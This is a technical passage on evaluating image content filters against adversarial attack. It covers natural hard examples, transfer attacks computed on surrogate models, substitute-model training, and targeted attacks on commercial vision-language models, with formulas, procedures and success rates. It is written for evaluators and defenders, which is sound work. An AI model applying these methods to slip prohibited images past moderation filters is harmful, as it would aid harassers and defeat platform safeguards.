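Filtering with one model exaggerates its weakness relative to others. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 10% of a pool of images, and 4% of the pool fools both. On the images that fool the first classifier, it scores 0% by construction, while the second scores 60%. Filtering with the second classifier would reverse the ranking, although the two are equally accurate on the full pool.

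ImageNet-A is biased against the ResNet-50 used to filter its images. That model scores 0.00% in the tests by Li and colleagues, whereas a newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.17%. This gap is small, but the filter may also favour networks that differ more from ResNet-50. Some of DeiT-base's advantage could therefore come from making different mistakes rather than fewer. An evaluator who wants to rank models should filter images with models of several different designs and leave those models out of the ranking.

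The bias from filtering with a particular model does less harm when the purpose is to measure an attack. A real attacker also has to filter with some surrogate model, and wants to know what share of that model's mistakes also fool the victim. The measured share describes an attacker who uses that surrogate, and a different surrogate may give a very different result.

### Doubtful labels

Filtering also collects labelling errors. If a photograph tagged as a dragonfly actually shows a beetle, a network that correctly recognises the beetle is counted as wrong, and the image passes the filter. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs had the wrong tag and all 814 of them passed, they would make up 9% of the 8,925 images that passed. Human review is therefore far more important for a filtered set than for a random test set.

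The review of ImageNet-A was good but left some errors. The volunteers who drew the boxes removed 127 of the 7,500 images, or 1.7%, because the images showed objects from several categories or nobody could recognise the labelled object even when told what it was. One picture labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and in another the supposed cucumber slices were eyeshades. Errors on this scale hardly affect the result of a network that scores 2%, but they limit how high a much better model can score.

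People also misclassify some of these images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. On ImageNet-A-Plus, both participants failed on 47 of the 600 images (about 8%). The networks also did worse on the images that people found difficult. A fair report would give the model's accuracy on images that several people label correctly without seeing the official answer.

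### Vision-language models and the 2026 audit

Scores on ImageNet-A improved quickly. In 2021, Li and colleagues cited a score of 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network trained with a huge amount of extra web data. They warn that such data may come from the same sources as the ImageNet-A photographs, so the network could have seen some of the test images, or very similar ones, during training.

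Recent models often learn from images paired with text. CLIP, for example, classifies a picture by comparing it with a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest match. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 of these vision-language models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, and tested standard CLIP, robust CLIP and the newer SigLIP2 on classification. Robust CLIP has had further training to resist small computed perturbations. It classified only 34.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, less than standard CLIP, while SigLIP2 did best in nearly every classification test.

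Jia and colleagues conclude that training against synthetic perturbations can make natural errors worse. This agrees with the small loss from adversarial training in the earlier ResNet-50 experiment, but the audit compares groups of different models, three standard OpenAI CLIP models and six robust ones. It also describes robust CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images as comparable in one place, but reports elsewhere that robust versions often do worse on standard benchmarks. Some of the loss on ImageNet-A could therefore be a general loss of accuracy. An evaluator can check this by comparing a robust model with the exact model its developers started from, on both ordinary and filtered images.

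The audit also supports the view that finding the object is a large part of the problem. In cluttered ImageNet-A scenes, heat maps of the regions that influence the answer were spread widely for CLIP and robust CLIP but stayed on the main object for SigLIP2. None of the 22 models was a large general assistant. Such assistants may do better, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did on rotated objects, so the relevant score is that of the model in use.

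The same audit includes RTA-100, 1,000 photographs of objects labelled with misleading words on stickers or handwritten notes. Robust CLIP classified 31.6% of them correctly. An attacker can prepare such an object with pen and paper, so tests of any model trained on text and images should include this attack.

### Test images from an image generator

Jia and colleagues also made a test set with an image generator instead of searching for photographs. They began with 20 text prompts for each of ten animals and fed them to Z-Image, an open-source generator. A genetic algorithm then combined and altered the most successful prompts over eight generations. One example of such a prompt describes two green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. The measure of success for a prompt p was

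ASR(p) = (number of generated images that the target classifier gets wrong) / (number of images generated from p).

The algorithm also favoured prompts whose images still matched a plain description of the animal. The resulting prompts had success rates above 84% against the target classifier, and standard CLIP classified only 38.25% of the final test images correctly.

Generated images do not count as natural errors because no camera took them, and their labels are less certain than those of photographs. The generator might draw a dog so strange that people would not call it a dog. The automatic check for this used CLIP, which belongs to a family of models being tested, so a person should also review the images.

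A successful prompt is more useful to some attackers than a single photograph because it can produce any number of new images, most of which fool the classifier. The memorization defence, in which a model rejects repeated inputs, would not stop these attackers because no two of the images are the same.

### Searching again for a deployed classifier

A fixed public set gradually stops representing an attacker who searches for new images, because developers can tune their models to it and its images can end up in training data. A model may then score well on ImageNet-A and still share many errors with current public models on photographs that nobody has collected yet. The collection method stays useful for longer, because an evaluator can repeat it with new photographs and a current surrogate model.

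To test the social network's filter, the evaluator would gather new prohibited pictures and set aside a random sample as a control. From the rest, the evaluator would keep only those that a public classifier for similar content misses, and reviewers would remove any that are not really prohibited. The evaluator would then run the network's own filter on both groups and report the share of each that it misses.

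Suppose the filter misses 2% of the control sample and 20% of the pictures preselected because they fooled the public classifier. A troll who loses an account at every failure loses 49 accounts on average before the first success with random pictures (1/0.02 − 1), but only 4 with preselected ones (1/0.2 − 1). However, if the public classifier misses 5% of prohibited pictures, the troll has to collect about 20 to find each one that fools it, and so about 100 for one success, twice the 50 needed with random pictures.

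## Making perturbations on one model and testing them on another

If cropping, rotating or drawing on the picture fails, the harasser can compute a bounded perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the filter. The attack needs no queries to the filter before the real upload, which matters to someone who may lose their account after one blocked upload.

An evaluator can imitate this attacker as follows:

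1. Choose or train one or more surrogate models, using only what the attacker could obtain.
2. Collect starting images and record the victim's answer to each of them unaltered.
3. Compute one perturbation per image on the surrogates, within the limit ε and without consulting the victim.
4. Save each result as an ordinary image file.
5. Submit each file to the victim once and compare the answer with the one from step 2.

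The fourth step, saving the image to a file, is easy to forget. Saving rounds the perturbation, because an image file stores brightness as whole numbers and a computed perturbation contains fractions. Some published tests skip the file and give the victim model the unrounded values, which an attacker who uploads a picture can't do.

### The sign method and its iterated form

Gradient attacks use the gradient, ∇ₓL, of a loss L(f(x), y), a number that grows as the model's answer f(x) moves away from the correct label y. The one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that increases the loss:

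x′ = Π[x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))]

The sign function replaces each positive number with +1 and each negative number with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The projection, Π, moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose four pixels have brightness (100, 200, 50, 250), the gradient is (0.3, −0.02, 0, 1.7) and ε is 16 steps. The method produces (116, 184, 50, 266), and the projection cuts 266 to 255.

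The second pixel changes by as much as the first, although its gradient is much smaller. An l_∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another. For small changes, the loss grows by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient. The largest possible sum is ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values, so many tiny effects can add up to a large increase in the loss.

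The gradient describes the model only near the starting image and may point elsewhere after a large step. The iterated method therefore takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))]

Here the projection also keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. With ε = 16, a pixel that began at 100 must stay between 84 and 116, however many steps the attack takes. A targeted attack replaces y with the target label and changes the plus sign before α to a minus, so that each step reduces the loss for that label.

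### Keeping the perturbation from fitting only the surrogate

An attack that works better on the surrogate can work worse on the victim. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 100 transfer attacks on the same 1,000 photographs, with an l_∞ limit of 16/255. Most of its tests used ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. Perturbations made in ten small steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, compared with 49.2% for those made in one large step. On VGG-16, another convolutional network, the ten-step perturbations succeeded on 36.5% of the images, compared with 54.6% for the one-step perturbations.

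The iterated attack had overfitted to the surrogate, exploiting details that the victim did not share. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in attacks on systems that match pictures with text. In *On Success and Simplicity*, they removed the last of the three usual stages of such attacks, partly to avoid overfitting, and the simplified attack transferred better.

Attackers have three common remedies. Momentum adds earlier gradients to the current one, with less weight on older ones, so a direction has to recur over several steps to have much influence. Input variation computes gradients on altered copies of the image, such as randomly resized and padded ones, so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact view. An ensemble combines several surrogates, so a change that fools only one of them is less useful.

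The benchmark's results on three vision transformers show how much these additions can matter.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Swin | PiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 28.1% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| Momentum, resizing and padding | 98.7% | 45.3% | 39.7% | 27.5% |
| Momentum and four surrogates | 99.4% | 65.3% | 52.6% | 32.2% |
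| OPS | 99.8% | 96.3% | 95.3% | 90.6% |

OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations, was the strongest attack of its kind in the benchmark, using only ResNet-50. An evaluator who tried nothing stronger than momentum would have reported 14.5% for ViT, less than a sixth of what OPS achieved. Wang and colleagues warn that many recent attacks are stronger because they compute extra gradients, and they ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use.

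Newer attacks are not always stronger. Variance tuning, which adjusts each gradient using gradients from nearby points, fooled ViT on 31.9% of the images, while two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, fooled it on only 13.2% and 15.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons, in which a new attack is tested against weak or unsuitable baselines. Evaluators should choose the strongest attack they have the resources to run, based on a common benchmark rather than the paper that introduced the attack.

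### Choosing or training the surrogate

An attacker can often download a surrogate model. The evaluator should record the surrogate's trained version as well as its architecture, because recent ResNet versions in a popular software library were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the old ones. The evaluator should also use several architectures, so that the result doesn't depend on one surrogate happening to match the victim. Such a match made a large difference when Alecci and colleagues tested surrogates against unknown victims.

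Further training can make a surrogate a better source of perturbations. The DRA attack first adjusts ResNet-50 so that its gradients better reflect how real images of each category are distributed. In the 2026 benchmark, DRA fooled ViT on 75.3% of the images, compared with 14.5% for the momentum attack on an ordinary ResNet-50. DRA fooled a network with adversarial training on 70.8% of the images, compared with 40.6% for the momentum attack.

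If no public model does the same job as the victim, the attacker can train one on the victim's answers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The attacker gets the victim's labels for a small set of inputs and trains a substitute (the paper's term for a surrogate) on the labelled inputs. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to make new inputs by moving each existing input in a direction that strongly changes the substitute's answer. The victim labels the new inputs, and the attacker trains the substitute again. After several rounds, the substitute has learned roughly where the victim switches from one label to another.

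The team tried this on a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by MetaMind. After 6,400 queries, the service misclassified 84.24% of the images the team had perturbed using the substitute. With a much simpler substitute, logistic regression, the attack succeeded 96.19% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

These historical results come from easy classification tasks and are weak evidence about current image filters. The procedure is still a useful test for an attacker who can send thousands of queries, but the harasser gets very few and could not train a substitute this way. The report should count the queries used to train the substitute, even if each perturbed image is submitted only once.

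### Getting a particular wrong label

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that targeted attacks transfer much less readily than untargeted ones. They compared five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Perturbations computed on one network usually made the others give some wrong label, but produced the attacker's chosen label on another network in at most 4% of cases. When the researchers computed perturbations on four networks together and tested them on the fifth, targeted success rose to between 11% and 46%, depending on the network attacked.

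Targeted attacks still transfer less well than untargeted ones in the 2026 benchmark, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack. Untargeted OPS fooled Swin on 96.3% of the images, while targeted OPS obtained the chosen label on only 24.8%. For L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to combine at each step, the corresponding rates were 86.4% and 84.3% on Swin, and 63.2% and 41.5% on ViT. The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for ten, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of requiring a chosen label.

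These results show why an evaluator can't choose a targeted attack by its untargeted score. Methods designed for targeted attacks aren't a safe choice either. L2T, which wasn't designed for them, beat Everywhere Attack, the best of the four specialised input-variation methods, on both networks. Everywhere Attack reached 54.7% on Swin and 23.0% on ViT.

### Results on commercial vision-language models

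Vision-language models accept a picture and answer in text. Their owners can use them as classifiers by asking, for example, whether a picture contains something prohibited. Researchers usually test attacks on them with a more general prompt, such as a request to describe the picture.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests a targeted attack of this kind, IAU-FOA, on closed-source commercial models. The attack uses a source picture and a target picture, which shows what the attacker wants the model to recognize. It changes the source so that five public surrogate models represent it more like the target. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, the image network DINOv2 and the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B.

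At each of 300 steps, the attack compares the two whole pictures and matches groups of smaller patches. It makes these comparisons on copies with altered brightness and colour balance. No pixel may change by more than 16/255.

To decide whether an attack succeeded, the team asked the victim to describe the altered picture and the target picture in no more than 25 words each. Another model, GPT-4o, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success. Under the rating instructions, scores between 0.5 and 0.7 mean that both descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or detail. A success therefore means that the victim described roughly the intended subject, not necessarily that it produced an exact label.

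In August 2026, the team tested five recent models on 1,000 pairs of pictures and compared IAU-FOA with two earlier attacks that used the same surrogates and limit.

| Victim | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
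| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

With 1,000 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the small difference between Sol and Terra could be due to chance. The GPT models resisted all three attacks better than the other two victims, but testing them with only the earlier attacks would have shown about half the vulnerability that IAU-FOA revealed.

The choice of attack mattered even more on six slightly older commercial models. With the same surrogates and limit, average success ranged from 0.1% for a method called COA to 75.0% for IAU-FOA. A low transfer rate can therefore be due to a weak attack rather than a robust victim. Newer models were not always safer. IAU-FOA succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 (75.6% of the pairs) than against Claude Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but more often against Gemini 3.7 Flash than against Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%).

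Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured untargeted success in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. Their method, GDA, concentrates the perturbation on the parts of a picture that match a short description of it, so a picture of a dog is changed more on the dog than on the grass. With three CLIP surrogates, GDA succeeded on 80.0% of captions by GPT-4o, 66.8% by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% by GPT-5.4. IAU-FOA succeeded less often against GPT-5.4, at 67.2%, but the two figures don't show which attack is stronger, because IAU-FOA had the harder task of making the model describe a chosen subject.

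In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report success rates of up to 93% without querying the victim and up to 97% with some queries. Both versions of the attack decide where to put the perturbation by covering parts of the picture and recording how a model's descriptions change. The first version uses a public model for this, while the second uses the victim itself. Each figure is the best result among the commercial victims, so neither is comparable to the 66.7% average.

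None of these tests measures how often a picture would get past a filter. A model might describe the wrong subject and still detect something prohibited when asked directly. To test a filter built on such a model, the evaluator should use the filter's own instructions and count how many blocked pictures become allowed.

### Counting only the errors that the attack caused

Suppose a victim classifies 800 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and 500 after a transfer attack. Half the altered images are now wrong, but the victim had already misclassified 200 of the originals. If those 200 are still wrong, the attack broke 300 of the 800 images that it could have broken, and its success rate is

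300 / 800 = 37.5%.

Reporting 50% as the attack success rate would count errors the classifier already made on the unaltered images. The 50% is still useful as the overall error rate on altered images, since the harasser doesn't care whether the perturbation was necessary. A report should give both figures and state the denominator of each.

The evaluator needs to compare the answers image by image, not just the totals, because a perturbation can accidentally correct an image that the victim used to get wrong. If this happened to 20 of the 200, only 480 of the 500 correct answers would come from the original 800, so the attack would have broken 320 of those 800 images, or 40%. For a targeted attack, the eligible images are those that did not already receive the wanted label.

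Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer on an altered image and give no error rates for the unaltered ones. This probably distorts their results for the adversarially trained network. The one-step, ten-step and momentum attacks reached 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against it, although their results differed widely elsewhere. Nearly all the targeted attacks scored below 1%. The most likely explanation is that the network misclassified almost 40% of the unaltered photographs. If its error rate on those was 39%, the momentum attack added only 1.6 percentage points, or about 2.6% of the images the network had classified correctly.

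The benchmark's averages are also misleading because they include the surrogate, the ResNet-50 used to compute the perturbations. Over all 13 models and defences, the ten-step attack averages 27.7% and the one-step attack 30.3%. Without ResNet-50, the averages fall to 21.7% and 28.7%. Including the surrogate therefore hides most of the one-step attack's advantage on unseen models.

### Adding a random-noise control

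Some images are so close to being misclassified that almost any disturbance will cause an error. To find out how many, the evaluator can make a second altered copy of each image by randomly raising or lowering every pixel by ε, then save it in the same format and submit it. If the noise causes errors on 40 of the 800 eligible images, its success rate is 5%, and the report should give this next to the 37.5% for the computed perturbation. This noise control also picks up errors caused by saving or resizing the files.

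A noise control is particularly important when another model judges free-text answers, because a vision-language model may describe a picture badly or differently without any attack. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, one weak attack barely changed how well LLaVA's captions matched the original pictures. The similarity score was 0.3151 without the attack and 0.3153 with it, but the judge still counted 17.6% of the attacks as successful. Some of those successes may have been ordinary caption errors, and a noise control would show how many to expect.

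Accidental success is less of a concern in a targeted test, because random changes to a picture of a dog rarely lead a model to describe a bus. Jia, Qin and colleagues report no noise control, but COA's failure serves a similar purpose. Its perturbations had the same limit and matched the target only 0.1% of the time, so chance explains very little of IAU-FOA's 66.7%.

### Surrogates that resemble the victim

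Transfer is easier when the surrogate and victim share training data or components. Zhang and colleagues point out that most earlier attacks on vision-language models assumed that the victim's image encoder was the same as the surrogate's or very similar. The image encoder turns a picture into numbers for the language model. In their tests with a CLIP surrogate, GDA succeeded on 55.4% of captions by LLaVA, whose encoder is also a CLIP model, compared with 39.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% for InternVL3.

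The overlap can be less obvious when there are many surrogates. One of IAU-FOA's five surrogates is InternVL3-1B, and two of the six open models in the main test are larger InternVL3 models. The attack succeeded on 91.0% and 87.1% of the pairs against those two, and on about 82% against each of two Qwen models. The shared family may explain part of the difference. Outsiders don't know what the owners of commercial victim models reused.

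A real attacker may benefit from overlap between the two models, so the evaluator shouldn't always remove it. A company that fine-tunes a public model can run the test twice, first with unrelated public models and then with the one it started from. Compared with the first result, the second shows how much protection would remain if an attacker learned or guessed which model the company had fine-tuned.

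### Tuning the attack on the victim

A transfer attack described as using no queries can still have been tuned on the victim model during development. Jia, Qin and colleagues chose three settings of IAU-FOA by comparing 12 combinations on 100 pairs of pictures against six commercial models, then reported their main results on the same six models. The tuning required about 1,200 altered pictures per model, far more than the harasser could submit.

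The effect was probably modest. All three attacks did about ten percentage points worse on the 1,000 pairs of the main test than on the 100 pairs. IAU-FOA's average fell from 85.5% to 75.0%, and those of the two earlier attacks fell from 69.0% to 58.9% and from 63.8% to 53.7%. The smaller sample was easier, so IAU-FOA's drop is little evidence that it was tuned too closely to that sample. The five models in the August test were not used to choose these settings, so the 66.7% is better evidence of what an attacker could achieve against an unfamiliar victim.

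An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping one public model out of the set of surrogates. The evaluator tries different settings against that model and chooses the best ones before submitting anything to the victim. Running five attacks on the victim and reporting the best has the same problem, unless the attacker is also allowed five submissions per picture.

### Comparing attacks at the same visibility

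Success usually rises with the size of the perturbation, so two attacks are comparable only if they are allowed to change the image by the same amount. This may not be the case even when they state the same ε. GDA has a limit of 8/255, but in its formula this is an average over the image. By default, every pixel gets a fifth of that average, and the rest of the allowance goes to the parts of the image that match the description.

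Suppose those parts make up a quarter of the picture and share the remainder equally. Each pixel there may change by

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 8 × 4 = 27.2 steps,

more than three times the stated limit. Zhang and colleagues report that the pictures look about as good as those from other attacks. Still, a comparison with an attack that may change no pixel by more than 8 steps is not a comparison under the same l_∞ limit.

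The evaluator should measure the largest change in the saved files and show a sample of those files to people. The file format may also weaken the attack. On the sample of 100 pairs, JPEG compression reduced IAU-FOA's average success from 85.5% to 80.3%. If the social network compresses every upload, the evaluator has to compress the test images too.

### When transfer is worth the attacker's effort

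Searching for natural errors is simpler for the troll than computing perturbations. Transfer is more useful to the harasser because it works even when the harasser can't choose the starting input, and it needs only one submission.

The harasser needs more expertise than the troll, but no longer has to invent or program the method, because Wang and colleagues have published their code, as have Jia, Qin and colleagues. The harasser still has to choose suitable surrogates, adapt the goal to the filter and find the computing power. Jia, Qin and colleagues used a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Zhang and colleagues used consumer graphics cards.

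Expertise does not make up for a poor or missing surrogate. In the Gmail study, perturbations made on even a nearly identical surrogate were far less effective than those made with the hidden model's own gradients. Many public models recognise ordinary objects, but a social network may have trained its filter on private examples of a category that no public model covers. The harasser would then have to build a surrogate from loosely related pictures, or train one on the filter's decisions and risk losing an account each time the filter blocks an upload.

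## Why different models make the same errors

An attacker with a surrogate needs the victim model to fail on the same inputs as the surrogate, whether they are unaltered photographs or images with computed perturbations. Results on ImageNet-A showed that two networks can share nearly all the errors in a specially filtered set, but an evaluator also wants to know how much overlap to expect on ordinary inputs. Accuracy doesn't measure this overlap, because two classifiers that each get 10% of their inputs wrong may fail on the same inputs or on completely different ones.

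### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure the overlap with error consistency. They run both models on the same inputs and count the share on which both are right or both are wrong, c_obs. Accurate models agree often by chance alone. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

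Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same inputs.

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of inputs and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 94%, κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67. Exactly one model is wrong on the remaining 6%, and because the two are equally accurate, each is wrong alone on 3%. Each model is wrong on 10% of inputs in total, so both are wrong on 7%. When one model misclassifies an input, the other therefore does too 70% of the time, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

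When both models have the same clean error rate r, the share of one model's errors that also fool the other is r + κ(1 − r). The average number of submissions needed for one success is 1 divided by that share.

| Clean error of both models | κ | Surrogate's errors that fool the victim | Average submissions, random inputs | Average submissions, screened inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
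| 10% | 0.67 | 70% | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 67% | 50 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 0.3 | 31% | 50 | 3.2 |

Screening on the surrogate reduces the number of submissions but not the number of photographs. At 10% clean error and κ = 0.67, the attacker still has to collect about 14 photographs per success. The table also shows that higher accuracy does little to stop this attacker. Cutting clean error from 10% to 2% makes a random search five times as long, but if the surrogate improves equally and κ stays the same, the screened attack takes almost the same number of submissions.

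An evaluator who knows the victim can directly count how many of the surrogate's errors also fool it, but needs enough errors for a reliable estimate. With 1,000 test inputs and 2% clean error, the surrogate makes about 20 mistakes. If 13 of those fool the victim, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%. Geirhos and colleagues warn that many publications still use a faulty formula for the confidence interval of κ, and instead simulate independent models to see how much agreement chance can produce.

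### How much image classifiers agree

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers to find out why years of reusing the same test set had done so little harm. They attribute this to the models' similarity. Over all 2,145 pairs, the two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. The models' average accuracy was 75.6%. If two models each had exactly that accuracy and agreed in this way on exactly 85% of the images, each would misclassify about 69% of the images the other got wrong, compared with 24% under independence.

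Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen convolutional networks and a group of people on unusual pictures, including line drawings and silhouettes. Pairs of networks shared errors more consistently than pairs of people did. The highest error consistency (κ = 0.793) was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in both depth and design.

The networks' errors had little in common with people's. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. This helps an attacker, because if the networks failed only on pictures that are hard for everyone, the troll's audience might not recognise the content either.

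Wrong labels can make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose 5% of the test images are mislabeled and both models give the true category for all of them, so these answers are scored as errors. If each model also fails independently on about 5.3% of the other images, its total error is 10% and κ is 0.47, although the models share no weakness. The attacker gains nothing from the mislabeled images, so the evaluator should check the labels of all images on which both models are scored as wrong before interpreting κ.

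The high agreement also may not extend to very different kinds of model. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) trained several small models on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other, but only weakly with those of other methods such as logistic regression and random forests. The models were deliberately unoptimised, so this is weak evidence about deployed systems, but it suggests that shared training data is not enough to make errors coincide.

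### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if one labels a cat a candle and the other labels it a lynx. This is the right measure for an untargeted attack, but it overstates the threat from a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model outputs the specific wrong label the attacker chose.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter measure for language models, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It uses the same formula as κ but calculates both observed and expected agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled one from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if each model gave the correct answer its average probability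 of being correct and split the rest evenly among the wrong answers. If the probabilities are not available, an evaluator can assign the chosen answer a probability of 1.

Suppose the two models from the worked example answer questions with four options. They give the same wrong answer on 4% of the questions and different wrong answers on 3%, so they agree on 87% + 4% = 91% of the questions. The expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 ≈ 0.813, and CAPA is about 0.52 instead of 0.67. When one model is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer only 40% of the time.

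Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that popular language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion by counting how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
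| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more. But accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither company nor architecture. One pair from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. An attacker could therefore pick an excellent surrogate by luck, and a defender who relies on having a different supplier could overestimate how different its model is.

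These results concern multiple-choice questions, not attacks. Random guessing is also too low a baseline for agreement if one wrong option is more tempting than the others. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend with capability, because two strong models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error when the key marks it wrong. Still, an evaluator who tests transfer with an old, weak surrogate may underestimate an attacker with a current one.

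### Features that people can't see

Models trained on similar data fail on similar photographs, which is not very surprising. Perturbations that fool two networks are harder to explain, because the attacker computes them from one network's parameters and the other network has different parameters.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the sharing to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

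E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E denotes the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if this still holds after the attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

For example, suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5. If the attacker can lower it by at most 0.2, the average stays at or above 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.9, the average drops to −0.4 and the feature now predicts the wrong category. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature, because the reward depends only on how well they predict the label.

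To test whether non-robust features really help classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else did:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target category, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on the true category.
3. They added a small perturbation that made the classifier assign the image to the target category.
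4. They replaced the image's label with the target, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on these images and labels in the usual way.
6. They tested it on the original test images, with nothing altered and the true labels restored.

Every image in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person, yet the new classifier did well on the ordinary test. When the target labels were chosen at random, the dog's visible shape carried almost no information about the label, so the classifier must have learned mainly from the perturbations. What it learned also worked on unperturbed photographs of real cats, so the perturbations contained patterns that occur naturally in such photographs.

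The same team also tried removing the non-robust features. For each original image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network responded internally to both in the same way. A new network trained normally on the altered images had good accuracy and a fair amount of robustness. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the new network had good accuracy but almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture.

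A simple explanation for transfer is that two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features affects both networks.

### Disputes about what the experiment shows

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that every perturbation works this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that use no such features. A new model trained on these examples can't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of trained parameters. There is little reason to expect an attack that exploits such a bug to transfer to another model.

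Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many of them may respond to small, highly predictive parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset. This would fit the finding that the average of several networks' perturbations can resemble a frog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are generally useful. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

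A published reply to the experiment accepts the finding but objects to the focus on small perturbations. It treats them as one case of a wider problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns that predict labels in the training data and fail when those patterns change. This reliance appears even without an attacker. Models can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet even when the photographs are filtered to leave only the finest detail and look plain grey to people. Adversarial training doesn't end the reliance. It made one network more robust to changes in fine detail but reduced its accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The reply therefore recommends that researchers build harder and more varied test sets.

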